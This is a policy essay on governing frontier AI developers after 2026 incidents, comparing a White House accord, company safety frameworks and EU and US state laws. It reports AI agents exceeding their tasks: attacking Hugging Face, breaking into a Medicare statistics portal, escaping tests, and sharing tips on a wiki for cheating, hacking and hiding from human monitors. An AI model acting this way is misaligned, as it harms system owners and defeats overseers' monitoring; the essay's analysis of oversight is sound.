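The accord's dates make it more than symbolic, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the companies will hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to test against. The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, and the board meeting is only an aim. The timetable is also not tied to releases, so a company could meet every date and still release a new model before an auditor had looked at its controls.

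Many developers and users are outside the arrangement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the September meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Chinese and European developers did not sign either. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the text is worded as if on behalf of every company "training and deploying" frontier models. Few companies train such models but many deploy them, and it isn't clear that any of the deployers will follow the accord.

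Smaller developers had already complained that the government kept the rulebook private in an earlier round of federal policy. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended an August White House meeting on regulating frontier models. Developers can't tell whether they comply with rules they can't read, and outsiders can't judge whether those rules are any good.

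Voluntary pledges have also been tried before. Crowell & Moring point out that President Biden obtained safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Those commitments did not prevent the incidents of 2026, though nobody knows how many others they may have prevented.

The federal government can stop a model using powers that lie outside voluntary governance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes a ban on releasing Anthropic's most powerful model to foreigners, which the government lifted on 30 June. Anthropic obeyed the order. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they are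 poorly suited to a danger that arises inside an American company, such as agents escaping from a test.

### How a capability threshold is supposed to work

The accord leaves the limits to the companies, so the ones that matter are mostly in the companies' own published policies, called safety frameworks. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities and sets a threshold for each. The developer tests new models against these thresholds, and if a model crosses one, the developer must put specified safeguards in place before going further.

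For example, a company might set its biology threshold at the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. If a model crossed that threshold, the company would need filters that block such requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to delay the release or, under a stricter policy, stop training.

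This method is attractive because a company makes the decision early, before it has a finished product or customers waiting. It works only if the threshold is clear enough that people can agree when a model has crossed it. "Doubles the share of novices who complete the task in a controlled trial" leaves less room for argument just before a launch than "significantly helps a novice", though such trials are slow and expensive. Even a precise threshold is of little use if no test can show whether a model has crossed it.

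Someone must also have the authority to act on the result. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found this unclear at several companies. At OpenAI, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which body could halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The veto over training runs in OpenAI's September guidelines is an improvement, but the company could withdraw it as easily as it granted it.

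### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the best-known commitment of this kind, a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

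The company's reason was that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones, which could make the world less safe. This is a serious argument, because if a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later with weaker safeguards, a pause by Anthropic would delay the danger by a month and then leave the public with the model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would also lose revenue that pays for safety research, and some of its influence over policy.

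But the new condition removes the commitment when it would be most useful. Companies are most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead. If all the leading developers adopted the same condition, at most one could be far ahead of the rest, so at most one would have to pause, and usually none would. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

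Anthropic is currently delaying training, so it has not stopped pausing altogether. But outsiders can no longer point to a promise if it decides not to pause. They can only approve or disapprove of its choice.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option of a coordinated pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. Such a pause would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The institute notes that the proposals do not specify what would start or end the pause, or who would decide.

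### OpenAI's Preparedness team

A framework also depends on the people who carry it out. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Senior staff in existing teams took over its areas, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity.

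OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told both Constantin's publication, The Next Web, and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. It also reported that several people with safety or ethics roles had recently left, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke.

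Neither account disputes that specialists in different areas now divide the work, so they disagree mostly about whether those specialists still amount to a team. For control, it matters more whether anyone puts their findings together. A model might fall just short of the thresholds in both biology and hacking, so that two specialists each clear it, but still be dangerous to a laboratory whose computers control its equipment. Jain could notice the combination if she had the time and authority to look for it, but public statements don't establish whether she does. They do show that OpenAI can reorganise the people who check its models without asking anyone outside the company.

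### Grading the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies four times, most recently in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six fields, from the companies' documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the fields they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each field, then averaged those results to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table shows the overall results and the three fields that bear most directly on control.

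| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
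| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for systems that match or exceed people, its research on controlling them, and its monitoring of models it uses internally. No company scored above a D+ in this category. Five of the nine companies signed the accord, so the other four would be unaffected even if the signatories kept every promise in it.

Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but it missed a C+ this time by only 0.02 points, a margin that a single reviewer could have closed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

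The institute is also not a neutral judge, since one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed its call to prohibit superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered its survey. Both fall under information sharing, so they affect the overall score but don't directly affect the three fields in the table. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral's models are open-weight, so it can't withdraw one after release. That makes some of the indicators a poor fit, but it also makes checks before release more important.

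A bigger limitation is that the reviewers mostly graded documents. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume it is true. Its evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's new training guidelines and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had the second-best grade for its safety framework a month before its agents carried out that attack. The grades are therefore useful for finding gaps in a policy, such as a threshold that nobody has to act on, but they are a weak guide to which company will have the next accident.

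### The case for self-policing

Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and there are good arguments for letting them. Their engineers know far more about the models than any official. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, only OpenAI had the records of the agents' actions and the staff who understood the software. A regulator without that knowledge might forbid something harmless and overlook something dangerous.

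Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. A law passed in January 2026 that required a particular score on METR's tasks for release would have been out of date by June, when METR could not get a robust result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies can change an internal policy in a week, while a legislature may need years to change a law.

Both arguments support a certain kind of rule more than having no rules. Mondaq suggests that a legal duty to have effective controls and independent tests would probably go out of date more slowly than instructions on how to build a model. It would also leave the technical details to people who understand them. The signatories themselves accepted that it may make sense to turn their four layers into law "over time". A company's superior knowledge is a reason to involve its engineers in testing, but also a reason for others to want access, because if only the company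 holds the evidence, it can decide what everyone else learns. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, ruled out asking how training had shaped the agents.

Companies have also held back models when no law required it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and in April Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small number of trusted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Both decisions show that internal tests can change what a company sells. But a few weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had released GPT-6 Astra despite its outside testers' doubts. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used its framework to reverse either decision.

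Self-policing through joint standards also carries a legal risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set these standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A voluntary accord can't establish which kinds of cooperation are lawful, as a statute could.

### Who audits the auditors

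The strongest precedent for the accord is financial auditing, where companies hire and pay their own auditors and investors still rely on the results. In the United States, however, state boards license accountants, and a firm that audits a listed company must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The board inspects audit firms' work and can fine them or revoke their registration.

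The act also addresses the conflict of interest that Desai describes. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so the auditor had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. The act bars audit firms from designing a client's financial information systems and then auditing the results, and it requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor and set its pay. The accord gives its board committee the auditor's reports but does not stop executives from choosing the auditor.

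An executive who wilfully certifies a false financial statement can go to prison for up to 20 years. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the audit firm BF Borgers $12 million and permanently barred it from auditing public companies for systematic failures in work that fed into more than 1,500 filings. An AI evaluator that wrote a careless report under the accord might lose its reputation or be sued by its client, but it doesn't need a licence, so no regulator could take one away.

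Even with all this, financial audits fail fairly often. BF Borgers did poor work for years before anyone stopped it. Auditing AI is harder, since accountants can check a company's figures against its records, using rules refined over decades. Desai mentions a new service that combines a standard security examination with tests of AI agents, which it repeats every quarter. That is frequent for accounting, but a company could change its model the day after a test and run the new version for three months before the next one.

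Defenders of voluntary audits could reply that many American companies hired auditors before federal law required it in the 1930s, because banks and investors wanted independent figures before they risked their money. Customers and insurers might put similar pressure on AI developers. A bank that wants to run an agent on its accounts has good reason to ask for an audit, and can go to another supplier if refused. This pressure could work well to protect customers, but it would do less for people who have no contract with the developer. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the attack.

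## What binding law requires and what it leaves out

Binding law can protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, because developers have to obey it even if they have no contract with the people at risk. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law aimed at developers of the most capable general models. All four require developers to report certain incidents and set penalties for those that don't. Only the EU law lets a regulator take a model off the market.

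### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

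The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories have to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 binds a company either way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta did not sign, so it can expect more questions from the Commission.

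These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has three main powers:

- Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's published text, it can request documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model, including its source code.
- Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's published text, it can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

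The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 could put outside investigators in a much stronger position, because experts the Commission appoints would not need a company's goodwill. Interviewed for *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger of the University of Montreal points out that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for access, so they have to weigh how hard to press.

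Article 93 is the closest thing in the four laws to a power to order a stop. But withdrawing a model from the market doesn't stop its developer from running copies internally, and the article doesn't mention halting a training run. The Commission could perhaps stop either activity by requesting a measure to reduce the risk, though no court has ruled on that.

So far the Commission has used only its power to ask questions. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about outside testing and monitoring, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented as the first test of the rules. It sent both companies more requests on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still didn't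 know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Fines would probably take much longer. Christoph notes that the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023 and opened cases within months, but imposed no fines in the first year.

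### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The act also protects certain employees who report dangers.

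SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal obligations, but only while the company keeps them in its framework. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So a company could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, without breaking the law.

California enacted two laws in 2026 about the people who check AI companies. As introduced, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 set out a plan for state-approved private organisations to certify AI models. Neither original bill let an official stop a model.

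The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of it copies California's wording, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services. Developers fund the office, which can add reporting requirements without a new law.

New York's original 2025 bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model it had itself found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final text has no such ban. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

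The final act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about safety. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of its share of the office's costs.

Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028. That text also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, bans payments that depend on the audit's result, and gives the auditor access to unredacted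 documents. The White House Accord has none of these rules. But the audit mainly checks whether a company has published the right documents and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
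| Developers with the most duties | Those whose models pose a systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
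| Who can have a model withdrawn under this law | European Commission | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Same as New York |
| Penalties by early December 2026 | None | None publicly known | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of $600 million, about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, or about 26 minutes' revenue. State penalties apply per violation, so several could add up, and a lawsuit by an attorney general would be embarrassing. But if a company stood to gain tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model a week early, the state penalties would give it little financial reason to wait.

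### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released in Parliament:

- **18 June (19 June in Australia):** After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent gets into the Medicare portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
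- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, which it found in a review covering billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learns of the breach.

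OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, but found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. The company had recorded the breach by day 54, 29 days before it sent the email.

A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days. Counting from 12 August, California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, had those laws been in force, on 15 August. But these deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which the three states define almost identically:

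- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- a loss of control causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

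The breach hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The last definition can apply without a victim, but it covers deception of the developer, and nothing public suggests that this agent deceived OpenAI. The three state laws would therefore almost certainly not have required a report.

The EU's rules would probably not have required a report either. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health or property, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. Services Australia rated the breach as low in impact, and it happened outside the EU. Nolan gives the EU deadlines as 15 days for serious incidents and two for the most severe. Article 55 of the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets the number of days, including five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Even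 if OpenAI had been required to report, the report would have gone to EU authorities. None of the four laws requires a developer to notify the organisation whose system its agent entered.

New York's original bill might have covered the agent's break-in. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says the bill's reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The agent's user had asked only for research. But OpenAI could have argued that reading files on a statistics server does not suggest a model could cause a billion dollars of damage, and a court might have agreed.

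A simpler rule would require developers to notify the owner of any system their agent enters without permission, within 72 hours of learning about it. Services Australia would then have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He now thinks it is better to give people partial information early. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and Australia's government is considering such a requirement.

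No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because the company found it only by searching old records after the attack on Hugging Face. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a developer a reason not to look, since a company that never reads its agents' records has nothing to report. If OpenAI had been required to check those records within a week and give notice within 72 hours, Australia would have heard about the breach by the end of June.

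Governments also need to be ready to receive the news. OpenAI's email sat unread for about a day and a half and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The three state laws partly address this by requiring an agency to set up a channel for incident reports.

### Who and what the laws miss

The Medicare agent was running inside OpenAI, and the laws are weakest on internal use. In all three states, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a model internally for months before having to publish a report on it. The internal risk summaries partly make up for this, but they are confidential, and California lets the developer set any reasonable schedule for them.

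Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers in Europe dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development, a requirement that would mean little if the exemption covered all development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

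On that reading, the Commission can punish an escape but do little to prevent one. Its case is stronger for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released that model when they joined the attack. But nearly all the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

The laws also rely on assessments that can become outdated. In the three states, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. Giving a model a better harness or letting it build up notes might not count, although either can change what the model can do. The Code of Practice handles this better by requiring signatories to update their reports when a change undermines their case that a model is safe, including a change in the tools it can use. But if an agent's notes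 change every day, even a conscientious company would have to decide how much change is enough to require an update.

Regulators need technical staff to judge what companies tell them. Christoph describes the EU unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for general-purpose AI by 2030. The European Commission can also draw on a panel of independent scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to emergency-management agencies, which have more expertise in disasters such as floods and fires than in AI. OpenAI's search for past incidents uses about 7,000 dedicated chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year at that rate. Regulators are unlikely to repeat that work, so they would have to check samples and require companies to preserve the original records.

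The state laws cover smaller developers less fully than they appear to. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must report critical incidents, but the main penalties in all three states apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue could fail to report an incident without risking those penalties. The state laws don't cover developers that use less computation. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 4% of the states' threshold and less than half the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

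A government may have no law it can use against a foreign AI developer. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said in SBS News' *Literally terrifying* that Australia was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening. Australia could bind companies that sell there, as the EU does. But a developer with no customers or staff in the country could ignore an order, even though its agents could still reach Australian computers.

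Recalling an open-weight model does little to stop people using it. The Commission could make a provider stop offering the model, but people could keep running and sharing copies they already downloaded. Someone who removes the model's safeguards with a little extra training is probably not a "frontier developer" under the state laws, since the original company did nearly all the training computation. None of the state laws requires a developer to wait for official approval before releasing an open-weight model.

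### Washington and Beijing

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to disclose incidents like these. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. It would fill several gaps in the state laws, but it has stalled in Congress.

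The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order that directs federal lawyers to sue states over these laws and threatens those states' broadband funding. The order can't repeal a state law, but a long lawsuit could discourage other states from passing one.

A second incident shows why a legal duty matters. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming wiki, to share tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed this publicly only after Reuters reported it. The Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, although the Commission wouldn't say when. But after the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat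 Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. He may be right, though the wiki comes closer than the Medicare breach to the states' definition of deception. Coverage would depend on whether hiding from monitors to cheat on tests shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI would be the first to judge that.

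The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already make companies hand over documents and sue them over unfair or deceptive practices. In September it confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and it would struggle to prove deception by a developer that had been honest about its risks. The inquiry may reveal more than the state laws do and still not lead to any rule about what developers may build.

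In September, the United States and China also announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could keep either government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But a government can only report incidents it knows about, and no federal law requires an American company to tell the U.S. government that its agents have broken into a foreign server. The dialogue also doesn't bind any developer.

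### The case against stronger law

Opponents of stronger law often argue that it would let China win the race to build the most powerful AI systems. If American developers have to wait for officials and Chinese developers don't, those systems may end up under a government the opponents trust less.

How much this matters depends on the rule. Telling a victim about a break-in within 72 hours would hardly slow anyone's research. Halting a dangerous training run for two weeks would take about 8% of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimate, but that may be worth it if the alternative is another attack like July's. The objection is much stronger against long, open-ended delays, and especially against a permanent ban that only one country adopts. Europe faces a related difficulty because the companies it regulates are mostly American, and President Trump has accused it of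 using its technology laws to target them. Strict enforcement could also lead a company to keep its best models out of Europe.

Another objection is that rules protect the largest firms. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 4%. OpenAI may support mandatory reporting partly because it can easily afford it. The states' revenue threshold largely answers this objection but leaves smaller frontier developers facing almost no penalties. Lawmakers could narrow that gap at little cost by penalizing any frontier developer that hides an incident, while requiring audits and frameworks only from the large ones.

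Different rules in each state also favour companies with big legal departments, and Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork. A single federal law would be simpler. The three states prepared for one by letting developers meet the incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal standard, once officials have approved it. So far no comparable federal standard exists, so the patchwork is a better reason to pass a federal law than to repeal state ones.

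The most persuasive objection is that lawmakers are regulating too early and will get the details wrong. Thresholds based on computation can miss a model that improves through better algorithms or tools. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were not ready. The states defined a critical incident with deaths and billion-dollar disasters in mind, but the incidents of 2026 were break-ins that killed nobody.

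But that mistake made the law too weak, and waiting would not have produced earlier notice for Australia. Legislators can also plan to revise their rules. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and New York's office can add reporting requirements itself. Incident reports would help show which rules to change or drop. Revision works less well for rules whose effects are hard to reverse, such as a licensing system that drives small developers out of business before anyone finds out it was too strict.

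Mandatory reports can also do harm if there are too many or they become public too soon. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, and a regulator that received a separate report of every failed attempt to open a locked file would struggle to find the serious incidents. Publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it would help attackers. Both problems have familiar solutions in cybersecurity, where companies often warn the affected organisation privately and allow time for a repair before publishing the details. A law could require immediate notice of successful break-ins and a monthly summary of failed attempts, so that officials could spot a rising trend without reading thousands of reports.
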